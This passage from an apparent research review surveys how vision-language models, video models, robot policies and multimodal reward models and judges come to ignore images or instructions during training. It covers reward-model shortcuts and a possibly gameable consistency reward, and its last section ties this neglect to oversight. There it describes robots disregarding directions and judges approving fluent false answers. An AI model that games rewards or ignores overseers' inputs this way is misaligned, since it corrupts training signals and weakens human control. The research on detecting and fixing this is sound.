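The three models trained on gray canvases each failed between 45 and 51 plot pairs that the untrained model had solved. In the pairs that all three failed, there were 40 individual plots that they all got wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. For 29 of those 39, at least one model trained on real diagrams also gave that answer. Random forgetting would not produce such agreement, and the errors cannot come from the training images, because the gray canvases contained no diagrams.

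The most common of these errors was to answer 1 when the correct coordinate was −1. The answers to geometry problems are mostly lengths and angles, which are positive. Training may therefore have biased the models toward positive numbers, which could have led them to drop a minus sign they had previously read correctly. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for all the errors.

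### Training on scenes that require the image

Ye and colleagues then built problems that a model could rarely solve without the image. They used the plots of labeled points described earlier and identified the target point only by a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". One question asked for the target's other coordinate and another for its label. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 of these prompts with GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the required format. They scored each plot separately, so the reward did not compare the two plots in a pair.

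The training plots contained 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. When the researchers replaced these test plots with gray canvases, accuracy was zero.

In one control, models trained on gray canvases instead of plots did not improve on the 20-point plots. This is unsurprising, because at most about 5% of their attempts were correct, which left them almost no correct responses to learn from.

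In the second, more informative control, the researchers kept the plots but added a caption from which the model could usually work out the answer. By step 30, these models earned almost the full reward, as did those trained on plots alone. But when tested on plots without captions, they had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the models trained without captions. Both groups had the same images and reward, but the captions gave one group another way to earn the reward.

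The encoder stayed frozen, so it supplied the same features for a given plot before and after training. The improvement must have come from how the language model used those features. This suggests that at least part of the original weakness was a failure to use information the encoder already provided.

The skill also transferred to questions the model had not trained on. On the 20-point plots, accuracy rose from 62% to 95% when the question named the point, and from 61% to 89% when an arrow also marked it. Pair accuracy on a separate set of named-point plots rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But the model improved by at most about five percentage points on tables and marked plots in a different visual format, so it had not become better at reading images in general.

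The results show that ordinary GRPO can teach a model to use an image when the problems require it. The same kind of data may not work as well in every setting, since mixing swapped clips into reinforcement learning had little effect on the omni-modal model discussed earlier.

### Penalizing answers that survive shuffled frames

Another approach is to keep the questions and change the reward. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos and compared its answers to each clip with and without shuffled frames. The reward was:

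r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct, and f is 1 if it has the required format. The penalty h is 1 if the model answers the original clip correctly and gives the same answer to the shuffled one. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu measures how little the model uses the video by the share of answers that stay the same after shuffling, on a separate set of five-option questions.

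Without the penalty, this share stayed between about 75% and 78% until roughly step 16, then rose to about 91% by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Xu interprets the rise as a sign that the model suddenly began taking a visual shortcut, in which it stops using the video.

The next table shows where the runs settled at different penalty strengths. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

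| Penalty λ | Unchanged answers | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

A stronger penalty clearly made answers more sensitive to the order of the frames, but it is much less clear whether it made the model use the video better. Shuffling leaves each frame intact, so the answer to a question like "What color is the car?" should stay the same. Under this penalty, a model that found the car in one frame and named its color correctly would count as taking a shortcut.

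The penalty may have taught the model to get such questions wrong. At λ = 1, a correct answer in the required format earns 0 if it stays the same when the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer earns 0.1. At λ = 2, that correct answer earns −1. The model earns the full reward of 1 only if it answers correctly on the original clip and differently on the shuffled one. For the question about the car, it could learn to name another color whenever it detects shuffled frames.

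Xu argues that the penalty removed the accuracy inflated by the shortcut and left a core of answers that depend on the video. As evidence, Xu notes that accuracy fell by 27 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, less than the 43-point fall in unchanged answers. But the table also fits a less favorable explanation. The share of correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling fell by 40 points, while the share of correct answers that changed rose by only 13, and the other 27 points became wrong answers. The model lost little real ability if the original answers were guesses from the question, but if they came from individual frames, the penalty damaged a legitimate use of the video.

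Removing the video would help separate these explanations, as would asking questions whose correct answer changes in a known way when the frames are reordered. For example, a clip of a door opening shows the door closing when played backward.

The sudden rise is also ambiguous. Shuffling the frames already left about three quarters of the answers unchanged before the rise began, so the model may just have become more consistent on questions it can answer from a few frames.

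Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters by adding a penalty of 1 for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalized run. When the penalty began before the rise, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%. When it began during the rise, the share ended at roughly 74–78%, and when it began afterward, the share stayed between about 78% and 88%. An early penalty therefore worked better over 50 steps. A longer late penalty might have worked as well, because in the run with a penalty of 1 from the start, the share first climbed to about 89% and fell only later in its 150 steps.

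Xu describes the work as a case study of one model and one type of penalty, and does not claim that the onset would occur at the same point with other models or penalties.

### Separate signals for perception

Several other methods keep the reward for the final answer but are designed to give more useful credit to the visual steps. Some favor responses that depend strongly on the image. Huang and colleagues' VPPO gives more weight to responses with high average dependence on the image and updates the model only on the 40% of tokens that depend most on it.

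*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe the image before reasoning about it. The method uses conditional mutual information to estimate how much each description depends on the image, and continues only from those that depend on it most. With 12 complete responses per problem, it averaged 70.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for an ordinary method that used 16. The reduction in computation is more noticeable than the 0.4-point gain in accuracy.

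A model can depend heavily on a diagram and still misread it. Zhang and colleagues found that descriptions that depended more on the image led to more correct answers on all six benchmarks, but that rewarding dependence alone worked much worse than rewarding it together with correctness.

Other methods check what the model claims to see. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a second model, Perceval, to find statements in a response that contradict the image. They then lower the advantage of the tokens in those statements:

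A′ = A − α · |A|

With α = 0.5, a false statement gets half the usual credit in a correct response and 1.5 times the usual penalty in a wrong one. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised a 3B model's average scores by about 4% on visual search, 3% on math and charts, and 1% on other perception tasks. It can only be as reliable as Perceval, which learned from a stronger model's labels.

In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) use separate training signals for the image encoder and the rest of the model. They ask the model simple questions about each diagram, such as the length of a certain side, and use its answers to update only the image encoder. The reward for the final answer updates the rest. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 35.2% to 37.2% for a 3B model and from 42.0% to 44.0% for a 7B model. When all parts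 of the model shared the same objectives, the average was 34.0%, which suggests that the separation mattered.

In the same comparison, VPPO scored 35.4% and 42.0%, nearly identical to GRPO's scores. Huang and colleagues had reported substantial gains for VPPO, but they trained on a larger and more varied dataset, while Cho and colleagues trained every method on Geometry3K.

These gains are all small compared with the 45-point improvement on the specially built plots. The comparison is uneven because those plots test one narrow skill, while the benchmarks test many. Still, a finer reward has limited effect if the model can already get the answer easily from the text.

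### What a training problem has to require

Ye and colleagues propose that a problem meant to teach a visual skill must be learnable and must require the visual evidence for a correct answer.

To check the first condition, they have the untrained model answer each problem 16 times with the image and 16 times without it, and calculate:

Δq = success rate with the image − success rate without it

A positive Δq shows that the image helps, but the model may not need it. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time with the image and 50% without it, Δq is 0.3, but the model can skip the image and still earn the reward half the time. The plot problems met a stricter standard, since the untrained model solved them without the image in only 0.3% of its attempts.

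The second condition follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If all the responses to a problem are right, or all are wrong, correctness provides no signal. With G responses and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that five responses include both right and wrong answers is 94% when the model succeeds half the time and 23% when it succeeds 5% of the time. If a plot were so crowded that the model never found the right point, the problem would require the image, but the model would learn almost nothing from it. For 92.9% of the plot problems, the image helped and the untrained model's 16 responses included both right and wrong answers.

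By these conditions, the weakness of Xu's penalty is that it penalizes models for ignoring frame order without ensuring that the questions depend on it. The plot problems instead use questions that require the visual input, and they leave the reward unchanged. The balanced pairs of photographs in early visual question answering had the same purpose, although those models learned from labeled answers.

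Not every problem in the training set has to meet the conditions. Ye and colleagues mixed plots with ordinary problems from ViRL39K and trained the 7B model for 30 steps. The table shows results from one run of each mixture.

| Share of plot problems | Change in target-finding on 20-point plots | Accuracy on ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
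| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

The untrained model scored 50.9% on the ordinary problems. When plots made up one third of the training data, the model got most of the improvement in target-finding and still scored slightly above 50.9% on ordinary problems, though about three points lower than when it was trained on ordinary problems alone. Training only on plots made it considerably worse at ordinary problems.

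Plots are an unusually easy case because a program can move one point and calculate the new answer. Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test. For these, someone first has to find out which questions need the image, and suitable counterexamples can be hard to find, as they were for some questions in the balanced dataset.

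## Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". Many of these models, also called policies, join a pretrained vision-language model to an action expert, a network that generates the next short stretch of movement. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the model learns to imitate the recorded movements. Unlike in visual question answering, where the text was the easy input and models neglected the image, these models often neglect the instruction, because the camera view alone may be enough to predict what the person did.

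### Why the scene gives away the task

Operators usually collect demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such data, a cabinet in view almost always means that the task is to open it. Each demonstration also has only one instruction, although it can contain hundreds or even thousands of pairs of images and movements (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *LA4VLA*).

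Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive a limit on how much the instruction can help:

I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is the conditional mutual information from earlier, with the instruction as the second input. Given the scene, the instruction can't reduce uncertainty about the movement by more than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If the scene reveals the instruction, it adds no information about the movement beyond what the scene provides.

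Suppose that a scene appears with one instruction in 99% of its demonstrations and with another in 1%. The limit is then:

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

An instruction carries 1 bit of information on average if two instructions are equally common, and 3.3 bits if ten are. If one instruction accounts for 99% of demonstrations, the average is only 0.08 bits, and about four fifths of that comes from the remaining 1%.

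Having many frames per instruction doesn't by itself make the instruction redundant. If two tasks are equally common in a scene, the first frame leaves one bit of uncertainty about which task the robot should do. But later frames show the arm heading for one of the objects, which reveals the task. If the task is clear after 20 of 200 frames, the instruction can contribute at most 0.1 bits per frame on average.

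A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore come within 0.08 bits of the lowest possible loss in the 99% case. Xu and colleagues conclude that training ends in such a policy, but the bound doesn't establish this, because the best policy still uses the instruction. When every scene has one task and every task has its own instruction, the demonstrations alone don't determine whether a policy will use the scene or the instruction.

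### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone to find out how much of the task the scene reveals. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on average across 24 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. In three of the groups, each scene has a single task, while in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene.

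| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the policy without instructions did about as well as one that picked a task at random. High scores on the other three groups are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

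Like the test of the text-only model that outperformed radiologists, this test measures how well a model can do without one of its inputs. It doesn't show that an ordinary policy ignores its instructions, and the 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal shows that this one used them when it had to. After training on varied real-world demonstrations, the policy without instructions had nearly 0% success in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, while the ordinary policy reached 55.2%. Lian and colleagues present the near-zero result as evidence that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. But the ordinary policy could hardly have done so much better if it had also learned to go by the scene alone.

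Removing the instruction from policies trained with it gives more direct evidence. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with three policies on LIBERO in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. On LIBERO-Goal, no policy exceeded 10.2% without the instruction. Part of these drops may come from the unfamiliar empty input, as with missing images.

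### Swapping the instruction

A stricter test is to keep the scene and change the requested task. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes that were feasible but rare or absent in the policies' fine-tuning data. On average, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

A robot can also fail at a new task because the task is hard. To separate this from the robot's tendency to repeat the old task, the researchers removed the original target from some of the scenes. Average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had caused a good part of the failures, but not all of them.

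In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of the object to pick up, always to another object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which learn to predict future video frames as well as actions. The table shows how often each policy made a committed approach to either object.

| Setting | Policy | Approached the object now named | Approached the original object |
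|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM (world-action) | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA (world-action) | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Physical robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Physical robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The physical tests covered six scenes, so the failure is not an artifact of simulation.

Yet the policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original tasks in LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Replacing only the nouns with random ones barely lowered it (96.6%). The policy evidently needed an instruction that resembled a familiar one, but the object's name had little effect in these scenes. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't determine the task, random nouns lowered success from 98.0% to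 81.5% and unrelated sentences lowered it to 11.7%.

The researchers also examined the policies' internal processing. Swapping the object's name changed the intermediate action predictions, and linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The claim that language is encoded but doesn't control the action rests on these results. The probe result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probes read the activations at the instruction's own tokens, where the name enters the network. They show that the name was still present after processing, but they don't show that the policy had found the object in the image. After fine-tuning, the activations at these tokens also varied more with the scene and less with the named object. Jiang and colleagues state that none of this establishes a causal mechanism.

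### When the instruction retrieves a movement

A policy can also fail in the opposite way, by using the instruction to select a memorized movement regardless of where the object is now. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies for both failures by recording where the gripper first closed.

One test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old location, so a second test kept the scene unchanged and named a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most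 attempts, π0.5 instead went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scene, even though it was now elsewhere.

For π0.5, this seems to contradict the swaps by Jiang and colleagues, in which it mostly approached the original object. The two results could be compatible if the original object often stood where the newly named one had been in training. Counting which object the arm approached can't distinguish between the two explanations. The choice of scenes may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues used only five pairs of scenes and requests for this comparison.

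Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, where they labeled 381 attempts by π0.5 under changed instructions or scenes. In 69% of attempts, the policy performed a movement it had learned in training, usually for the scene's original task but sometimes for another task or a mixture. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27% and made no coherent movement in only 4%.

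The policy still used vision to make small adjustments to these movements. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. But when they swapped two objects and then shifted them, in all nine attempts the arm followed whichever object was now near the familiar place. A test that moves the target only a short distance would therefore make the policy appear to locate the named object, when it may only be adjusting a memorized reach.

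Zhang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 had failed to find the moved object or had found it and gone elsewhere. Attention from the object's name did shift to the object's new position, which did not happen in π0 or π0-FAST. They then blocked one of two routes by which the instruction can affect the action:

- On the grounding route, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the action expert then reads the image tokens.
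- On the direct route, the action expert reads the instruction itself.

A stricter count excluded grasps that a memorized location could explain. By that count, the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the grounding route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 therefore used visual input, but the direct route steered the arm toward the object's old location. With the direct route blocked, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same location in those scenes, so ordinary training does little to favor one over the other.

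### Demonstrations that separate the cues

A policy that follows the scene instead of the instruction needs training data that pairs the same scene with several instructions, while one that follows a memorized instruction needs data that pairs the same instruction with scenes requiring different movements. LIBERO-Goal provides only the first kind of data. When Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 new requests in LIBERO-Goal, it often performed one of the ten demonstrated tasks instead.

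They therefore added the second kind by mirroring or shifting simulated scenes, transforming the recorded movement to match, replaying it and keeping the attempts that succeeded. They then trained on each original demonstration together with its counterpart. Average success in tests where objects had swapped places rose from 36% to 59%.

An early version of this data, made by mirroring LIBERO-Object scenes front to back, cut success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. Mirroring changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. The instruction no longer determined the movement, and the policy could not easily tell from the image which movement was right. Useful counterexamples have to look different as well as require a different action.

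### Hiding the visual cue during training

When nobody can collect such data, training can make the cue harder to use. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, call their method task scrubbing. They add a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. The training loss is:

L = L_action + w · L_task

The classifier learns to lower L_task, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the image-processing part of the policy, so that part learns to make the classifier fail. The constant w sets the strength of this effect.

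In the main experiment, each of two LIBERO tasks had its own camera angle during training. The researchers swapped the angles at test time, so a policy that relied on the camera view would attempt the wrong task. The table gives averages over three training runs, without and with scrubbing.

| Policy | Success with exchanged views | Attempts that followed the view | Success with familiar views |
|---|---|---|---|
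| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The untreated policies learned from the same demonstrations, yet π0 almost always followed the view and SmolVLA never did. The data are therefore not the only cause of the shortcut. SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still failed 90% of the time when the views were exchanged.

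The method failed in one of three runs with π0.5, where about 90% of attempts still followed the view. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w partly by how well a policy did when the cues were swapped, which requires knowing which shortcut to expect. All their experiments involved only two tasks, and with many tasks, the features that reveal the task may include the objects the robot has to handle.

Scrubbing did not erase the cue either, since probes trained afterward could still identify the task from the image features. The researchers think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction the more stable signal. Simply penalizing attention to the image worked less well. π0 still followed the view in 68% of attempts, even though, by the researchers' measure, the instruction had become the dominant influence on its action features.

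### Learning language and movement separately

Another approach is to train a policy to link words to movements before it can come to rely mainly on images. Lin and colleagues first showed that this link can be weak. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction and changed the image. With the matching image, the policy moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time. This fell to 63% without an image and to 35% with an image from the opposite movement, below the 50% expected by chance.

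They then cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short segments, wrote an instruction for each and pretrained a policy on them without images, giving it only the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Pretraining on a mix of this data and ordinary demonstrations raised average success by 17.8 points on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark, and by 3.4 points on LIBERO, compared with no pretraining. Pretraining on the image-free segments alone also did better than pretraining on ordinary demonstrations alone. These results are only indirect evidence of better instruction following, because a policy can often succeed at these standard tasks by following the scene instead of the instruction.

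In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order, pretraining the action expert on images and movements without language and adding instructions afterward. They argue that an untrained action expert picks up visual shortcuts and then damages the language abilities of the model it is attached to. Both orders improved results, so part of the benefit may come from any suitable pretraining of the action expert.

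Their comparison also shows a trade-off. LangForce's training rewards actions that carry information about the instruction that the image doesn't already provide. In LIBERO-Goal scenes, it completed 11% of tasks with a newly named object, while π0.5 completed none. But when the objects moved and the instruction stayed the same, it completed 4%, compared with 38% for π0.5. Strengthening language's influence may have made the policy worse at adapting to the scene. APT scored 20% and 10% on the same two tests when the researchers also fine-tuned its vision-language model.

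Scores for newly named objects vary a lot between papers. π0.5 scored at most 1% in this comparison but averaged 29.6% in tests by Zhang and colleagues on three groups of the same benchmark. One possible reason is that the changed instruction did not always reach the policy. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions before running their own tests.

### Guidance at run time

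It is also possible to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the policy. Fang and colleagues have the policy predict a movement with the instruction and another without it, then extend the difference between them:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

At ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the right.

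On the 50 new tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained policy supplied the prediction without the instruction. The method was better at stopping the familiar behavior than at producing the requested one, since the rate at which the robot wrongly completed the original task fell much more, from 60.9% to 36.2% with the separate policy.

It can also backfire when the instruction itself retrieves the wrong movement. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced reaches to a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Their alternative treats the two routes separately. The action expert in π0.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in small steps. At each step, the method replaces the predicted change v with:

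v + 5 v_g − v_d

v_g is the part of v that disappears when image tokens can't read the object names, and v_d is the part that disappears when the action expert can't read the instruction. The method raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% in LIBERO-Object scenes with moved objects, while success on the original tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. It can only amplify an existing connection, so it did not help with barbecue sauce, a name that hardly directed attention to the right object.

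### Results on physical robots

Several of these fixes also improved results on physical robots.

| Fix | Test | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Paired demonstrations | Objects at unseen positions | 8% → 88% |
| LangForce training | Picking up one of four vegetables | 59% → 81% |
| Task scrubbing (SmolVLA) | Cup color and background exchanged between tasks | 47.5% → 92.5% |
| Image-free pretraining, mixed with ordinary demonstrations | Standard manipulation tasks | 38.3% → 83.3% |
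| Run-time guidance by Fang and colleagues | Alternative instructions | up 17.2 points |

In the first result, the policies were trained on 400 demonstrations each, so the gain did not come from extra data, but each policy made only 40 attempts (3 successes against 35). The experiment also measured whether a robot finds a moved object, not whether it obeys a new request. The scrubbing result comes from one trained policy per condition. Gerigk and colleagues did not try scrubbing on a physical robot with π0.5, the policy for which scrubbing had been least reliable.

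Zhang and colleagues report only simulation results for their guidance method and their experiments with blocked routes. The comparisons of policies trained with and without instructions also come from simulation, as do the swap results for world-action models.

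## Whether ordinary training leads systems to ignore inputs that oversight needs

People oversee AI systems partly through the inputs they provide. Some of these inputs are directions, such as an instruction, a stated limit or a command to stop. A robot ignores a direction if it reaches for a familiar object when someone has named another one. Other inputs are evidence, such as a photograph that a model has to inspect when it grades another system's answer about it. If the model ignores the photograph, it may approve an answer that is fluent but false.

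Developers use multimodal models as judges to filter training data, select outputs and supply rewards, as Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) note in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. A judge that ignores the image can therefore pass its errors on to the models it helps train.

### Reward models that barely need the image

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. It learns from preference data, in which each question comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The usual loss is the logistic loss from earlier, with the difference between the two scores as the margin:

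L = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = r_chosen − r_rejected

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference in scores, a reward model that recognizes the typical wording of rejected answers can get as low a loss as one that checks the image.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how well reward models can pick the preferred answer from its wording alone. They built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, using three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from other models. In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details added. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in models' answers. The table shows how often the reward models scored the chosen answer higher on held-out pairs from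 the same dataset, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Images in training | Images at test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

On familiar data, a model that never received an image scored within 1.7 points of one that always did, so the image was nearly redundant.

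The learned rules often failed on unfamiliar data. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they came from different ones. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues trace this to the details that POVID's creators added to make the rejected answers. These often described things the question had not asked about, so a model could learn to penalize such details without checking whether they were true. The text-only models remained accurate on pairs balanced for length, so length was not the main cue.

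The researchers then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model trained on the same data got them right. On average, the ordinary reward models were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Some of this gap may come from ambiguous or mislabeled pairs, which any model would find difficult. Still, its size suggests that the models with images relied on much the same cues as the text-only model.

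Their remedy, shortcut-aware training, trains a text-only model alongside the full one and gives each pair a weight in the full model's loss:

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

If the text-only model has a loss of 2.0 on a pair and the full model has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the text-only model's loss is 0.1 and the full model's is still 0.5, the weight is 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text alone is not enough. The image removes some share ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves. When both models predict as well as their inputs allow, the average weight is roughly 1 / (2 − ρ), which is 0.5 if the image removes none of that uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. The method can emphasize pairs that need the image, but only if the dataset contains them.

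Shortcut-aware training raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a broad test of vision-language skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without this selection. Selecting answers with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while using the shortcut-aware version raised it to 44.5. A poor reward model can therefore make a system's outputs worse than using none, although another model, GPT-4o, assigned these scores.

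### Rewarding verdicts that reverse

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, tried to build image use into the judging process. Their judge compares two responses in fixed steps. It describes the images, lists each response's claims, checks them against its descriptions, and only then evaluates and scores the responses. During reinforcement learning, it can receive a reward of up to 0.2 for the right format, 1 for choosing the better response and 1 for consistency.

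To measure consistency, the researchers swap the two responses and the judge's notes about them, then have the judge write its evaluation and scores again. The judge earns the point if its preference reverses with the order. Without this reward, the judge picked the first response about twice as often as the second. Adding the reward largely removed that imbalance.

The trained judge chose correctly in 77.0% of cases on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gain came from the fixed steps, which raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on reasoning without any training.

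The consistency reward is based on swapping the order of the candidate responses without changing the evidence. A judge that always prefers the more fluent response would pick the same one in either order, so it could earn the reward without using the image. Kumar and colleagues concede that a judge could in principle earn the reward with coherent text that doesn't depend on the image, though they think this would be difficult. They also note that the reward gives the judge no added incentive to use the image when the text is enough.

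Consistency was highest with the right images, lower with a blank gray square, and lowest with images from other examples. That test used the model before training, so it doesn't show whether the reward made the judge rely more on images.

### Explanations that lower a judge's threshold

A model judge can use the image and still be too easily persuaded by text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. The table shows average results for 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

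| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as a persuasive argument. It also made them accept more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the decline in error detection.

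Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers, d′, from its threshold for accepting an answer, c:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from about 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from about −0.46 to −0.84. The judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but were more willing to accept any answer.

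Generic text that resembled an explanation had a small effect in the opposite direction, so an explanation's support for the specific answer seems to matter. Replacing the images with blank ones lowered d′ in 40 of 44 comparisons, so the judges were using the images. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

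However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Telling judges to be conservative or to solve the question first helped on average, but the benefit varied between models, and one model did slightly worse with the conservative instruction.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges by changing the evidence. Suppose a chart has a bar at 40, and the reasoning that the judge has to assess says 60. The researchers edit the bar to 60, which makes the reasoning true, and check whether the verdict changes. Their grounding score is:

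score = verdicts changed by the edit − verdicts changed by harmlessly re-encoding the image

They also measured how often each judge, when shown the unedited image, preferred correct reasoning to reasoning with a false visual claim. This detection rate was higher than the grounding score for every judge on the two larger datasets, by 0.32 on average. The typical judge responded to only about half the edits to details it could otherwise read.

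A low grounding score therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false claim in all 22 examples from one dataset but had a grounding score of zero. Khanbayov and Kurban call this a false alarm because an auditor who used only the grounding score would wrongly conclude that the judge doesn't use images. The warning is fair, but the judge still kept its verdict when the evidence changed. Whether this matters depends on how often the judge will be given images that contradict its priors. Neither measure predicted how often a judge would choose a visually wrong answer from several candidates, although eight judges are too few to settle whether either measure can.

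Among the nine judges, the newest, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the highest average grounding score (0.70) and detection rate (0.87).

### Preference training with the images removed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on preference data without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as before but calculates the score from the model's own probabilities:

r = β · log [ p(answer | image, question) / p_ref(answer | image, question) ]

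Here p_ref is the answer's probability under a copy of the model from before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. An answer gets a high score if training has made it more likely.

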